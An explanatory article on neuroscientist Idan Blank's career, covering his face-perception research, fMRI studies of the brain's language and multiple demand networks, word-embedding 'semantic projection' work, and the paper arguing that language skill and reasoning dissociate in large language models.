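# Idan Blank: from brain imaging of language at MIT to the study of language models at UCLA

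## Training in Tel Aviv and at MIT, 2005 to 2019

Idan Asher Blank is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who studies how people understand language. He works mainly with brain imaging, but he has also written about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, mainly by predicting words. LLMs write fluently, and readers tend to take fluent writing as a sign of thought. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on how closely language and thought are linked in the human brain, which Blank spent most of his training measuring.

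Blank began his studies in 2005 at Tel Aviv University, in the Adi Lautman Interdisciplinary Program, which takes fifteen students a year. According to the university, students design their own curriculum with a mentor, enter a department in their third year, and normally graduate with a master's degree but no bachelor's. Blank studied mathematics, psychology and theatre arts. According to UCLA's *Highlighting Faculty Member Idan Blank*, he nearly completed an accelerated master's in theatre directing but "somehow ended up getting an MA in Psychobiology instead". His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an MA in psychology, summa cum laude, in 2011.

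His supervisor was Galit Yovel, who studies how people perceive faces. According to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Galit Yovel*, she did her postdoctoral training with Nancy Kanwisher at MIT before joining the Tel Aviv faculty in 2005. After Tel Aviv, Blank also went to Kanwisher's laboratory.

### Faces as points in a space

Blank's first paper was about faces rather than language. In *The structure of face–space is tolerant to lighting and viewpoint transformations*, Blank and Yovel (2011) studied how people recognise a face when the light or the angle changes. They used a theory called face–space, in which each face a person knows is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the more two faces differ, the further apart their points are.

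The theory explains a good deal about face recognition, but it has difficulty accounting for changes in lighting. Two pictures of a man called Jim, taken under different lamps, may differ more from each other than a picture of Jim differs from a picture of Dan under the same lamp. Some of Jim's points would then lie closer to Dan's than to one another, so distance seems useless for telling the two men apart.

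To get around this problem, Blank and Yovel dropped the requirement that all pictures of Jim lie close together. Following the psychologist Roger Shepard, they required only that the pattern of distances between faces stay the same. If Jim looks more like Dan than like Joe under one lamp, he should also do so under the other. Someone could then recognise Jim by his position relative to everyone else, even if the whole arrangement has moved.

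To test this, they had 24 volunteers rate the similarity of 36 unfamiliar men's faces, two at a time, from 1 (identical) to 7 (extremely different). Each volunteer rated 1,332 pairs and saw the faces in only one lighting, either from the front or from above. Averaging the ratings gave each face, in each lighting, a list of 35 numbers for its similarity to the other faces. A face's front-lit list matched its own top-lit list far better than it matched the lists for other faces. A randomly chosen pair of lists for the same face correlated more strongly than a randomly chosen pair for different faces about 94% of the time.

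A second experiment changed the angle from a frontal view to one turned 60 degrees. This time the same 11 students rated both sets, three weeks apart. The figure was 91 in 100 for ratings averaged over the group and 72 in 100 for single raters, so the effect is weaker in individuals but still present.

No participant in either experiment compared two pictures of the same man across conditions, so knowing that both pictures showed Jim could not have shaped the ratings. Blank and Yovel conceded another possible explanation, that the brain might strip out light and angle before judging similarity, in which case all the ratings would come from one abstract space. They preferred their own account partly because other laboratories had found neurons that respond to faces only from particular views.

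In Blank and Yovel's account, facial identity lacks "a positive intrinsic essence". A face belongs to Jim because it differs from other faces in a constant way. They end the paper by citing the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who had argued something similar about the value of words. Blank later encountered a similar geometry in word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words in a space according to which words appear near them in text.

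### Kanwisher and Fedorenko

In 2011 Blank moved to MIT for a doctorate in cognitive science. Kanwisher had become known there, and earlier at Harvard, for her work with functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly. When nerve cells are more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to them, and oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood. The scanner detects that change in small blocks of tissue, called voxels, a few millimetres on a side. Each voxel holds a vast number of cells. The blood response trails their activity by several seconds, so fMRI is much better at locating activity than at timing it.

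In the 1990s Kanwisher's team showed people in the scanner pictures of faces and objects, and looked for parts of the brain that responded more strongly to the faces. They found a small patch on the underside of the brain, now known as the fusiform face area. According to the Kavli Prize (2024) account, the patch was in a slightly different place in each person, so Kanwisher located it in each brain before measuring how it responded to other images. Neuroscientists had long argued over whether the brain works as one distributed network or as a set of specialised modules. Later research found that it has features of both, but the face area was a clear case of a module, and Kanwisher's group went on to look for others. The McGovern Institute's *Nancy Kanwisher Shares 2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience* (2024) lists regions that respond to places, to music and to what other people think.

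Evelina Fedorenko applied this approach to language. She had done her doctorate at MIT with Ted Gibson, who studies how people process sentences, and later with Kanwisher. Kanwisher had hardly worked on language before, and Fedorenko came to see that as an advantage because it freed her from assumptions in earlier research. "We really kind of started from scratch," she told Trafton (2025) in *Looking under the hood at the brain's language system*. After her doctorate in 2007, she stayed for a few years as a postdoctoral researcher, and she and Kanwisher worked out how to find the language regions in individual people's brains.

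Sources differ on who supervised Blank. MIT's library lists Kanwisher alone as his thesis advisor. His biographies on UCLA's *Idan Blank* and The Conversation's *Idan Asher Blank* describe him as working with both Kanwisher and Fedorenko, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced his thesis defence under "Kanwisher & Fedorenko Labs". The difference is probably administrative, since Fedorenko spent five years on the research faculty of Massachusetts General Hospital and joined the MIT faculty only in 2019.

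### Finding a network in one brain at a time

The main thing Blank took from his mentors was a tool called the functional localizer, a short scan that finds a brain network separately in each person. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version for language in *The Extended Language Network*, and they ran it with 772 people.

The participant lies in the scanner and reads twelve words that appear one after another, each for 450 milliseconds, and form a sentence. On other trials, twelve pronounceable nonwords appear at the same pace. A drawing of a hand follows each string, and the participant presses a button, a task meant only to keep them alert. Three trials of one type fill an 18-second block. A run has sixteen blocks and a few rests and lasts about six minutes, and each participant does two runs.

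Sentences and strings of nonwords both make a person look at letters and perhaps sound them out, but only sentences have word meanings to retrieve and a structure to build. In every voxel, the researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences, which cancels whatever the two responses have in common. They then lay large search zones over the brain, drawn from where language responses tend to fall across hundreds of people. Within each zone, they define the person's own language region as the tenth of the voxels with the biggest difference. They use a separate run to measure how strongly these regions respond to sentences, because voxels picked for a high score will score high in the same data partly by luck.

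The task also has a listening version, in which people hear clear passages and passages too degraded to follow. This version picks out almost the same core frontal and temporal areas, which suggests that the reading version doesn't only find areas for reading.

Most earlier imaging studies left out the individual step. Researchers aligned everyone's brain to a common template, averaged the activity at each point, and reported the peaks. But brains differ in their folds and in where the functional areas fall among them. Wolna and colleagues marked the fifth of the voxels that responded most to language in each of 706 native speakers of English, then overlaid the maps. Even the most consistent spot in the brain belonged to that fifth in only about 78% of people. If, at some point on the template, half the participants have a language region and half have a region that responds to any hard problem,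 the average will show a point that responds moderately to both, even though no participant has such a region.

Blank's work started from a finding that Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher published in 2011, the year he arrived, as *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*. They used the localizer to find each participant's language regions, then recorded activity in those regions during mental arithmetic, memory tasks and tests of cognitive control. Most of the regions responded to sentences and barely to the other tasks. These regions make up the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere.

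The hardest case was Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, which some researchers thought specific to language and others thought a general-purpose workspace. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found adjacent subregions of both kinds, each in at least 90% of individuals. Forty people read sentences and nonwords, and between 13 and 16 of them did each of six other tasks in an easy and a hard form. One subregion responded to sentences but responded little to the other tasks. The other responded more to the hard form across tasks involving words, numbers and locations on a grid. The border is not perfectly clean, since the rear part of the language subregion also responded to difficulty in verbal memory and in one test of cognitive control. Still, a group average over this area would mix the two subregions'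 responses, which could help explain why the dispute had lasted so long.

The region that responded to difficulty belongs to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. This network also has a localizer, described on the *Localizer tasks* page of EvLab, Fedorenko's laboratory. Participants watch squares light up in a three-by-four grid and try to remember which ones did. The squares light up one at a time in the easy version and two at a time in the hard version, and researchers subtract brain activity during the easy version from activity during the hard one.

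A region can be called "selective" only relative to the tasks tested. Wolna and colleagues compared language with a single memory task, and they acknowledge that testing music or nonverbal communication might change their conclusions about some areas. Also, fMRI can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. Evidence from brain damage helps to show whether it does. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* reviews studies that link damage in the language network to impaired language, with other abilities spared.

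### The thesis and the postdoctoral years

The early experiments used single sentences, sums and grids, so they showed little about what either network does when a person follows a story. Blank studied this question, and in particular whether the multiple demand network helps with comprehension whenever it gets difficult, which the early experiments had not ruled out.

In his student profile at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Blank posed wider questions. He wanted to know what it means "to understand" something, whether one can define meaning "in a cognitively significant way", how the brain represents meaning, and how language mechanisms work with other mental functions to construct it. As a first step, he was using fMRI to study the two networks in people at rest. He was also studying how people process the meanings of objects, using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields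 produced by brain activity and tracks its timing far more precisely than fMRI. Years later, he summarised the programme on his UCLA page as "I want to understand how humans understand."

Blank defended his thesis, *The functional architecture of language comprehension mechanisms: fundamental principles revealed with fMRI*, on 21 July 2016. In it he mainly addressed the last of the questions he had asked as a student, and left the question of what meaning is for later. He argued that a model of comprehension has to specify which distinct mechanisms are involved and how they divide the work, and that brain imaging can help to find this out.

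In *The Functional architecture of language comprehension mechanisms*, Blank called his approach "unprecedented in studies of language", referring to its combination of existing methods. He located the regions in each participant and used naturalistic material, such as stories, instead of artificial tasks. This choice of material is important for studying the multiple demand network, because a memory quiz after every sentence is itself a demanding task, and activity in that network might reflect the quiz. He also tested the differences between regions directly, because an effect that passes a statistical threshold in one region and narrowly misses it in another does not show that the two regions differ. In studies published between 2014 and 2020, he used these methods first to compare the language network with the multiple demand network and then to look for divisions of labour within the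 language network.

From 2016 to 2019 he stayed with Fedorenko as a postdoctoral associate at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research. He continued his imaging work, and with Swathi Kiran and Fedorenko he wrote about what imaging can offer to research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. He also returned to the question of meaning, speaking at UCLA, Harvard, MIT and Pisa between December 2017 and May 2019 about what kind of knowledge people have when they know what a word means. By then he had begun to look for that knowledge in word embeddings. He joined UCLA's psychology department in July 2019.

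## Experiments on the brain's language network, 2014 to 2020

### Two networks, at rest and during stories

Comparing a region's responses to sentences and sums shows what activates it, but not whether it works with other regions when a person simply follows a story. In 2014 Blank, Kanwisher and Fedorenko studied this second question by examining whether activity in different regions rose and fell together. Activity fluctuates throughout the brain, even at rest, and regions that work together tend to fluctuate together. The researchers located the language and multiple demand networks in each participant, then recorded activity in both during rest and during stories.

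In both conditions, activity in the language regions rose and fell together, and so did activity in the multiple demand regions. Correlations between the two networks were weak or negative. A clustering algorithm given only the correlations sorted the regions into the same two groups. At a conference that year, Blank and Fedorenko reported that the split also held in the cerebellum and in structures beneath the cortex.

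### Which network follows the story

The language network and the multiple demand network could be separate systems and still both process a story as it comes in. Earlier experiments suggested this, because activity in the multiple demand network had often increased when a sentence contained a rare word or a temporary ambiguity. Researchers tended to assume that both networks follow language closely, and in much the same way in everyone. Blank and Fedorenko (2017) tested that assumption in *Domain-General Brain Regions Do Not Track Linguistic Input as Closely...* by measuring how similar brain activity was in different people who heard the same story.

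They measured the correlation between listeners' brain activity, a method Uri Hasson and colleagues had introduced in 2004. Suppose a region's activity in one listener, Anna, is 1, 4, 2 and 5 at four moments in a story, and the average for the other listeners is 2, 5, 3 and 6. Anna's numbers are lower, but they rise and fall at the same moments and by the same amounts, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. If the others' average were 5, 3, 3 and 5, the correlation would be 0. The main thing the listeners have in common is the story, so a high correlation suggests that something in the story drives the region's activity, and researchers don't have to guess in advance what it is.

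Forty-five people took part. The 19 in the main experiment heard one to four stories, each about five minutes long, including a Grimm fairy tale and "Elvis Died at the Florida Barber College". Kanwisher and Gibson recorded the readings. The team had edited the texts to include many constructions that are hard to process, and reading times from 181 other people confirmed that difficulty varied within each story. The stories therefore had many passages where the multiple demand network could be involved, if it helps with difficult language.

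Blank and Fedorenko removed any activity that matched activity in the auditory cortex, so that the sound of the voice alone could not produce a correlation. They also repeated the experiment twice, once with two of the same stories and once with an unedited story that Jim O'Grady had told on stage. The table gives the average correlations, with the multiple demand network divided into a frontoparietal part and a cingulo-opercular part, which includes the insula and areas near the midline.

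| Network | Main experiment | First repeat | Second repeat | Same person, same story twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, left hemisphere | 0.280 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.160 |
| Language, right hemisphere | 0.210 | 0.172 | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Multiple demand, frontoparietal | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| Multiple demand, cingulo-opercular | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.097 |

None of these correlations is high, partly because fMRI is noisy. Even the auditory cortex, which follows sound very closely, reached only 0.45. Blank and Fedorenko treated this value as the ceiling and squared the correlations, which gives how much of the variation in one signal another accounts for. By this measure, the left language regions reached about 41% of the ceiling, and the two parts of the multiple demand network reached about 12% and 9%.

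There was another possible explanation. People may find different passages hard, in which case the multiple demand network could follow the story closely in each person but at different moments. To check, Blank and Fedorenko had 15 people listen to the same story twice, some about an hour apart and others many months apart. If the network followed the story in a personal way, its activity should have matched across the two hearings. It matched less well than activity in the language network did, as the last column shows. (The values there are lower overall because they compare two single recordings, without averaging over a group.)

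Still, almost all the correlations in the multiple demand network were above chance, so the network does follow stories to some extent. It might also follow them in fluctuations too quick for fMRI to detect. Other researchers had found that suspense in films changes the network's activity similarly across viewers. Blank and Fedorenko suggested that the network's activity may reflect how attentive a person is, and that the network may help with comprehension only in unusual conditions, such as constant noise or a foreign language. Researchers later used Blank's fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to score language models.

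The multiple demand network seemed to contribute little to ordinary listening, yet researchers had found it active in many language experiments. Blank and Fedorenko suspected that this was because participants often had to do tasks that required extra effort, such as matching sentences to pictures or deciding whether a string of letters was a word. In 2020 Diachek, Blank, Siegelman and Fedorenko tested the idea on data from 30 experiments with 481 participants. The network responded more when people had a task than when they only read or listened, and more to lists of unconnected words than to sentences. In many of the experiments without a task, its activity was no higher than when people stared at a fixation mark. The researchers concluded that the network does not carry out the core operations of comprehension, such as keeping earlier words in memory or predicting later ones.

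*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* describes a more controlled comparison than pooled experiments, which differ in many ways besides the task. The same 52 people read sentences and nonwords under six task conditions, from passive reading to questions about meaning. The language network responded strongly to sentences in all six. The multiple demand network responded to both sentences and nonwords when there was a task, which fits the explanation Blank and his colleagues had given.

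In 2022, Shain, Blank and colleagues reported that the language network itself responds to a story's demands on working memory. However, the two networks may not account for all the extra work of understanding a hard sentence. *Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand* identifies a region in the right frontal lobe that belonged to neither network but whose activity changed with linguistic difficulty.

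### Syntax and Broca's area

Blank also looked for parts of the language network that specialise in different tasks. An obvious candidate for such specialisation is syntax, the structure that makes "the dog chased the cat" mean something different from "the cat chased the dog". Several prominent theories assign syntax to a particular part of Broca's area. According to *Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children*, Angela Friederici places the core of syntax in the rear part, the pars opercularis, while Peter Hagoort has proposed the pars triangularis, which lies in front of it.

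Researchers usually look for syntax in the brain by comparing sentences that use similar words but differ in complexity. For example, "the reporter who the senator attacked" is harder than "the reporter who attacked the senator". According to *Syntactic complexity and experimental demands*, from a Max Planck Institute, most such studies found that the more complex sentences produced extra activity in Broca's area. In one experiment, people judged whether sentences were plausible, checked whether they were true and looked for nonwords. All three tasks activated the rear part of Broca's area, while the other active regions varied with the task, so the Max Planck researchers treat the rear part as the core region for syntax.

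In 2016 Blank, Fedorenko and two colleagues proposed that the whole language network responds to syntax and that earlier studies had missed this in some regions. Some language regions respond weakly to language of any kind, so a difference between simple and complex sentences is harder to detect there. When the team located the language regions in each person, they found responses to syntactic complexity throughout the network. They also noted that patients with damage to many different language regions have similar trouble with complex sentences. In his thesis, Blank took the imaging result to suggest that the mind does not handle syntax separately from other aspects of language.

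In 2020, Blank, Fedorenko and two colleagues reported on three experiments with designs that other researchers had used to argue for a brain area for syntax. In one, participants read sentences with an error in either word meaning or grammar. In another, they read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure, and in the third they judged whether such pairs meant the same thing. They found no region that responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning in any of the three experiments.

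These results are evidence against the idea that one region handles syntax while the others do something else, but they don't show that a single mechanism handles both syntax and meaning, since one region could contain a separate mechanism for each. In the study of 9- to 10-year-olds, average activity did not separate syntax from meaning, but the fine pattern of activity across voxels did in two temporal regions and in the pars triangularis. The same article cites recordings by Murphy and colleagues from electrodes inside the brain, which showed neighbouring sites at the back of the temporal lobe that responded only to word meaning or only to phrase structure.

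Some imaging results still support the theories that favour Broca's area. In the meta-analysis *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, the most consistent activity for syntax was in the pars opercularis, although the analysis also found a wider network that included the back of the temporal lobe and parts of the right hemisphere. *Supramodal sentence processing in the human brain* (2022), co-written by Hagoort and based on more than 200 participants, also found that regions contribute differently to processing complex syntax.

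Evidence from brain damage is less favourable to them. In *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*, every patient who both spoke ungrammatically and had the classic difficulty with unusual word orders had damage that reached the back of the temporal lobe. Older studies may therefore have wrongly attributed problems that began elsewhere to Broca's area. But according to the article, studies of brain damage generally link sentence comprehension to the back of the temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe, which does not suggest that comprehension is spread evenly across the network either.

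The term "Broca's area" is itself one difficulty in this dispute. In 2020 Fedorenko and Blank published "Broca's area is not a natural kind" in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. A natural kind is a grouping that exists in the world, such as a chemical element, and not only in how we classify things. They argued that Broca's area is only an anatomical label. It covers both the language subregion and the neighbouring multiple demand subregion, so a claim that "Broca's area does syntax" might be about either. The three-task experiment illustrates the problem, because an area that is active in every task could be processing syntax or responding to effort. Fedorenko and Blank wanted researchers to say which functional area they meant, so that such claims could be compared.

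### How much text a region takes in

Many theories divide the network by timescale instead, with some regions processing single words and others combining words over longer stretches. Lerner and colleagues found evidence for such a division in 2011. They played people O'Grady's story intact, with its paragraphs, sentences or words in random order, and backwards. Shuffling the words should make activity differ between listeners in a region that combines information across whole sentences, but not in one that combines information only within words.

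Lerner and colleagues found a hierarchy of brain areas. Areas in the middle of the temporal lobe responded reliably to every version, even the backward one. Areas further along the lobe responded reliably only when words or sentences were in order, and some frontal areas only when whole paragraphs were intact. The hierarchy seemed to run through the language network.

In *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, Blank and Fedorenko (2020) doubted that language regions differ in how much of the preceding speech affects their responses. Lerner and colleagues had matched brains by anatomical location, which can mix language regions with their neighbours, and had not directly compared the regions. Blank and Fedorenko played the recordings, which they got from Hasson's group, to 19 people whose language regions they had located individually.

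Across the seven language regions together, shuffling the story's paragraphs or sentences did not change the correlation between listeners. Shuffling the words lowered it, and playing the story backwards lowered it much further. So the network seems to combine words into phrases and sentences, but not sentences into a story. When analyzed separately, three temporal regions seemed to need only intact words, and the other four seemed to need sentences. But when Blank and Fedorenko compared the regions directly, the only reliable difference was that one in the middle frontal gyrus had a somewhat longer time window than the others.

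Some tests came close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Without the middle frontal region, a comparison limited to shuffled sentences and shuffled words gave a p-value of 0.057. When the researchers chose small patches of cortex to make the difference as large as possible, the value was 0.047. They considered that effect very weak, partly because they had used the same recordings to decide which difference to look for. The experiment could detect differences, since nearby voxels that responded less strongly to language did differ in their windows. Even so, the researchers described the main result as "lack of evidence, and not evidence for a lack" of differences.

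They did not dispute that the brain as a whole has a hierarchy. The auditory cortex had a shorter window than the language network. The default mode network, which helps people follow events in a narrative, had a longer one and showed no reliable response to shuffled words. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* likewise describes the default mode network as the last stage, where the brain integrates paragraphs and events.

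Electrode recordings have since found different windows inside the language network. In 2024 Tamar Regev, Fedorenko and colleagues reported on 22 patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, who read sentences and scrambled material. Groups of neurons fell into three types, with windows of about one, four and six words, and all three types were scattered across the network. Lerner and colleagues were therefore right to expect several timescales, but those timescales don't appear to divide the network into regions. fMRI could easily miss such an arrangement because each voxel adds together the activity of many neurons, a limit Blank and Fedorenko had noted in their own experiment.

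### The evidence from 2024 to 2026

In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (2024), Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev review the case for treating the network as a unit. It responds when people listen, read, speak or type, and it also responds to signed languages. It looks similar in speakers of very different languages. The left hemisphere isn't essential, since a child with early damage there can develop a working language network on the right. The review describes every part of the network as sensitive to language at several scales, from the sounds in words to sentence structure. It uses the name "Broca's area" only for an area that plans speech movements and lies outside the language network.

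In a study published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Shain and Fedorenko addressed the objection that the localizer creates the network it is meant to find, because it selects whatever responds to sentences and gives the selection a name. According to Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network* (2026), they analysed scans of nearly 1,200 people and grouped brain areas by how their activity varied together over time, as Blank had done on a much smaller scale in 2014. They analysed each brain separately and did not use the tasks to define the networks. A language network appeared in the left frontal and temporal lobes even when they used only scans from tasks without language, such as matching coloured squares. Its shape differed from person to person but stayed the same in each person whatever the task.

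Fedorenko is an author of both publications, and her laboratory has produced much of the evidence for the network. But Blank and Fedorenko could already cite 2019 work by Braga and colleagues, who found a network in resting brains that overlapped closely with the one the localizer picks out. The network's existence is now less doubtful than the claim that its parts all do the same work. Its borders are also uncertain. Fedorenko and colleagues write that neighbouring areas may have no sharp boundaries between them, and that researchers are still working out what the language areas outside the core frontal and temporal regions contribute.

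## The UCLA laboratory and the turn to language models, 2018 to 2024

Blank started at UCLA as an assistant professor of psychology and gained a second appointment in linguistics in July 2020. According to his curriculum vitae, he joined the university's Brain Research Institute in November 2020 and its doctoral programme in neuroscience in January 2021. The Conversation lists his current rank as assistant professor.

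His group, the BlankLangLab, continues the work he began at MIT. It studies which parts of comprehension have their own mental machinery and which share machinery with other abilities. It also studies how language relates to fluid intelligence, common sense and thinking about other people's thoughts. The researchers mainly use fMRI, but also run behavioural experiments and computer simulations. In a second line of research, they compare what AI systems learn about words and concepts from text with what people know. In an undated profile for UCLA, Blank wrote that "no current artificial system comes close to processing language like humans do".

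Many of Blank's collaborators come from his MIT years, and Fedorenko remains the most frequent. Kyle Mahowald, now at the University of Texas at Austin, worked with Blank and Fedorenko on the 2016 study of syntax, and Anna Ivanova, now at Georgia Tech, has also written with both. In 2020, Blank and Cory Shain reported that the language network predicts upcoming words as people listen to stories, which is also what LLMs learn to do. At UCLA, Blank and Jonathan Kao have co-supervised Ebrahim Feghhi, a doctoral student, since 2022. Blank also leads the UCLA part of a project on predicting people's preconscious responses. Shrikanth Narayanan heads the project, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds it from 2022 to 2026. The dblp page *Idan A. Blank* lists three 2025 papers he wrote with Narayanan's team on signs of depression or suicidal thinking in eye movements and brain activity.

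### Semantic projection

Blank was working on language models well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), a preprint from February 2018, addressed the question he had been asking in his talks about what people know when they know the meaning of a word. Blank and Gabriel Grand, then at Harvard, contributed equally, with Francisco Pereira and Fedorenko as coauthors. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2022.

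The word "dog" conveys only part of what a person knows about dogs. That part is hard to test in people because the word also brings the rest to mind. A computer that has only processed text has no other information about dogs, so if it can place them correctly on a scale of size, that information must have been available in how people use words.

Grand and colleagues used word embeddings from GloVe, an algorithm that had processed about 42 billion words of web text and assigned 300 numbers to each word. Used as coordinates, these numbers place words that appear in similar contexts close together. Other researchers had found that the distances between words match people's ratings of similarity fairly well, and that some directions in the space have a meaning. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

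But the single distance between two words can't capture all the ways people compare things. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size, less similar in intelligence and very different in how dangerous they are.

The solution was to draw a line through the space from "small" to "large" and see where each animal falls along it. Subtracting the numbers for "small" from those for "large" gives the direction of the line. An animal's score is then the inner product of its own numbers with that direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

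score(horse) = horse · (large − small)

Dividing the score by the length of the line would give the exact position along it, but the order of the animals would stay the same.

Suppose each word has only two numbers. If "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (4, 3), the size line is (3, 1). A horse at (4, 1) scores 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13. If "safe" is (3, 1) and "dangerous" is (2, 5), the danger line is (−1, 4).

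| Animal | Invented embedding | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (4, 1) | 13 | 0 |
| Tiger | (3, 5) | 14 | 17 |
| Wasp | (1, 4) | 7 | 15 |

The tiger is closer to the wasp (2.2) than to the horse (4.1) in overall distance. In the same embedding, it is next to the horse when measured along the size line and next to the wasp when measured along the danger line.

Grand and colleagues actually used three words for each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine possible lines between them, because a line between two single words is unreliable. Any one of the nine typically pointed about 57 degrees away from the average of the other eight.

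They tested the method on nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports and US states, and 17 features, including size, danger, cost and gender. For each combination of category and feature they tested, 25 people rated every item on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed, such as the temperature of cities, and kept the other 52.

The median correlation between the projected scores and the human ratings was 0.47. Individual raters agreed with the rest of their group at a median of 0.76, which limits how well any method could do. Given that limit, projection explained about 37% of the variation it could have. Projection also put a median of 65% of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 73% for agreement between people. The preprint describes this as 90% of the upper bound, which is generous because guessing would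 give 50%. Projection covered roughly two-thirds of the distance between guessing and human agreement.

The results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names and gender but −0.15 for cities and cost, so the method did not usefully predict which cities are expensive. Both measures were reliably better than chance in 31 of the 52 combinations.

To test whether a few obvious cases produced the successes, since "huge" probably often appears near "whale", the researchers removed the ten most extreme items, one by one, from each of the 31 successful combinations. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement between people fell about as much, so the extreme items were easier for people too. The correlations also depended on using both ends of the line. With only the words for "large", and their equivalents for other features, the median correlation over all 52 combinations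 was 0.18.

The experiment shows that text contains a good deal of information about the physical and social world, and that a simple calculation can extract some of it. It doesn't show that people learn this way. Grand and colleagues called it a proof of principle, and pointed to people blind from birth, who know which colours are similar although they have never seen any. They also had to supply the lines themselves, because nothing in the embedding marks the direction from "small" to "large" as more important than countless others. They left open how to find the directions that matter to people. When the journal version came out, some news sites reported that computers could now understand complex words and concepts, which goes well beyond the paper.

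By then Blank had moved on to larger models. In November 2020 he gave a plenary talk, "Understanding NLP's blackbox with the brain's blackbox and vice versa", at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of natural language processing (NLP) systems. In 2021 he co-authored a study comparing the internal activity of language models with brain recordings, and his laboratory presented its first results on whether models learn who did what to whom in a sentence.

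### Language and thought in large language models

ChatGPT's release made the relation between language and thought a public question. Two months later, in January 2023, Blank and five colleagues posted a preprint on it, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the final version in 2024. Mahowald and Ivanova shared first authorship, and Blank was third, followed by Kanwisher, the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and Fedorenko. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* argues that people make two related mistakes about LLMs.

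The first mistake is to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. This works tolerably well with people, because a person who talks sensibly about a subject usually knows something about it. But it led some users to attribute intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The second mistake is to assume that whatever is bad at thinking must be bad at language. Critics make this mistake when they cite a model's poor arithmetic as proof that it is a poor model of language. The two assumptions are logically equivalent, each being the contrapositive of the other, so enthusiasts and critics of LLMs may share a premise.

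To avoid both mistakes, Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence into two kinds. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a beautiful 5 days in New York" is acceptable although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

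The authors classify knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine as formal competence, and general knowledge about the things words refer to as functional competence. The semantic projection results suggest that this line is hard to draw in practice, since GloVe learned facts about the size of animals solely from which words occur together.

#### The evidence from the brain

The distinction is based on evidence from the brain. Besides the fMRI evidence that the language network hardly responds to other kinds of thought, the paper cites studies of patients with brain damage. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, continue to speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when the test uses pictures.

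Some of Blank's other work indicates that the separation isn't complete. In 2019 he, Paunov and Fedorenko reported that activity in the language network is synchronised with activity in the theory of mind network, which people use to infer what others think. A 2022 manuscript by Sueoka, Blank, Ivanova and others reported that the language network reliably tracks meaningful material that contains no words. Both findings make the distinction between the networks a matter of degree, but neither contradicts the paper, whose argument requires the networks to be distinct and also to work together.

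Mahowald and colleagues then draw two conclusions about language models from the brain evidence, the first stronger than the second. The first is that nobody should infer how well a model reasons from how well it writes, so benchmarks should measure the two separately. This requires the brain evidence to show only that language and thought can exist without each other. The second is that models should be built the way the brain is. This further assumes that the brain's division of labour is also a good design for a machine, and they call this part of their argument speculation.

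#### The verdict on the models of 2023

The paper concludes that language models have very good formal competence, at least in English. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail, such as "Bert knew what many writers find" and the ungrammatical "Bert knew that many writers find". A model trained on about as much language as a child might hear chose the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Models also make verbs agree with distant subjects, even in nonsense sentences where the meaning gives no help. They accept some very rare constructions, including one with only 58 examples in seven billion sentences, while rejecting others that are just as rare. Some linguists had argued that no system could learn such things from strings of words alone.

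The results for functional competence were much more mixed. For each ability that functional competence requires, the paper presents evidence from the brain alongside the performance of models.

| Ability | Evidence from the brain | Weaknesses of models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Relies on the multiple demand network | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 had trouble with larger ones |
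| World knowledge | Can survive the loss of language, and the reverse | False statements, and answers that changed with the wording of the question |
| Tracking a situation | Probably relies on the default mode network | References to things that don't exist, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." |
| Social reasoning | Relies partly on the theory of mind network | Scores below chance on stories about false beliefs once researchers added simple controls |

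Models could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", for example, but when told that the syntax was better, they often failed to infer that the semantics was better too.

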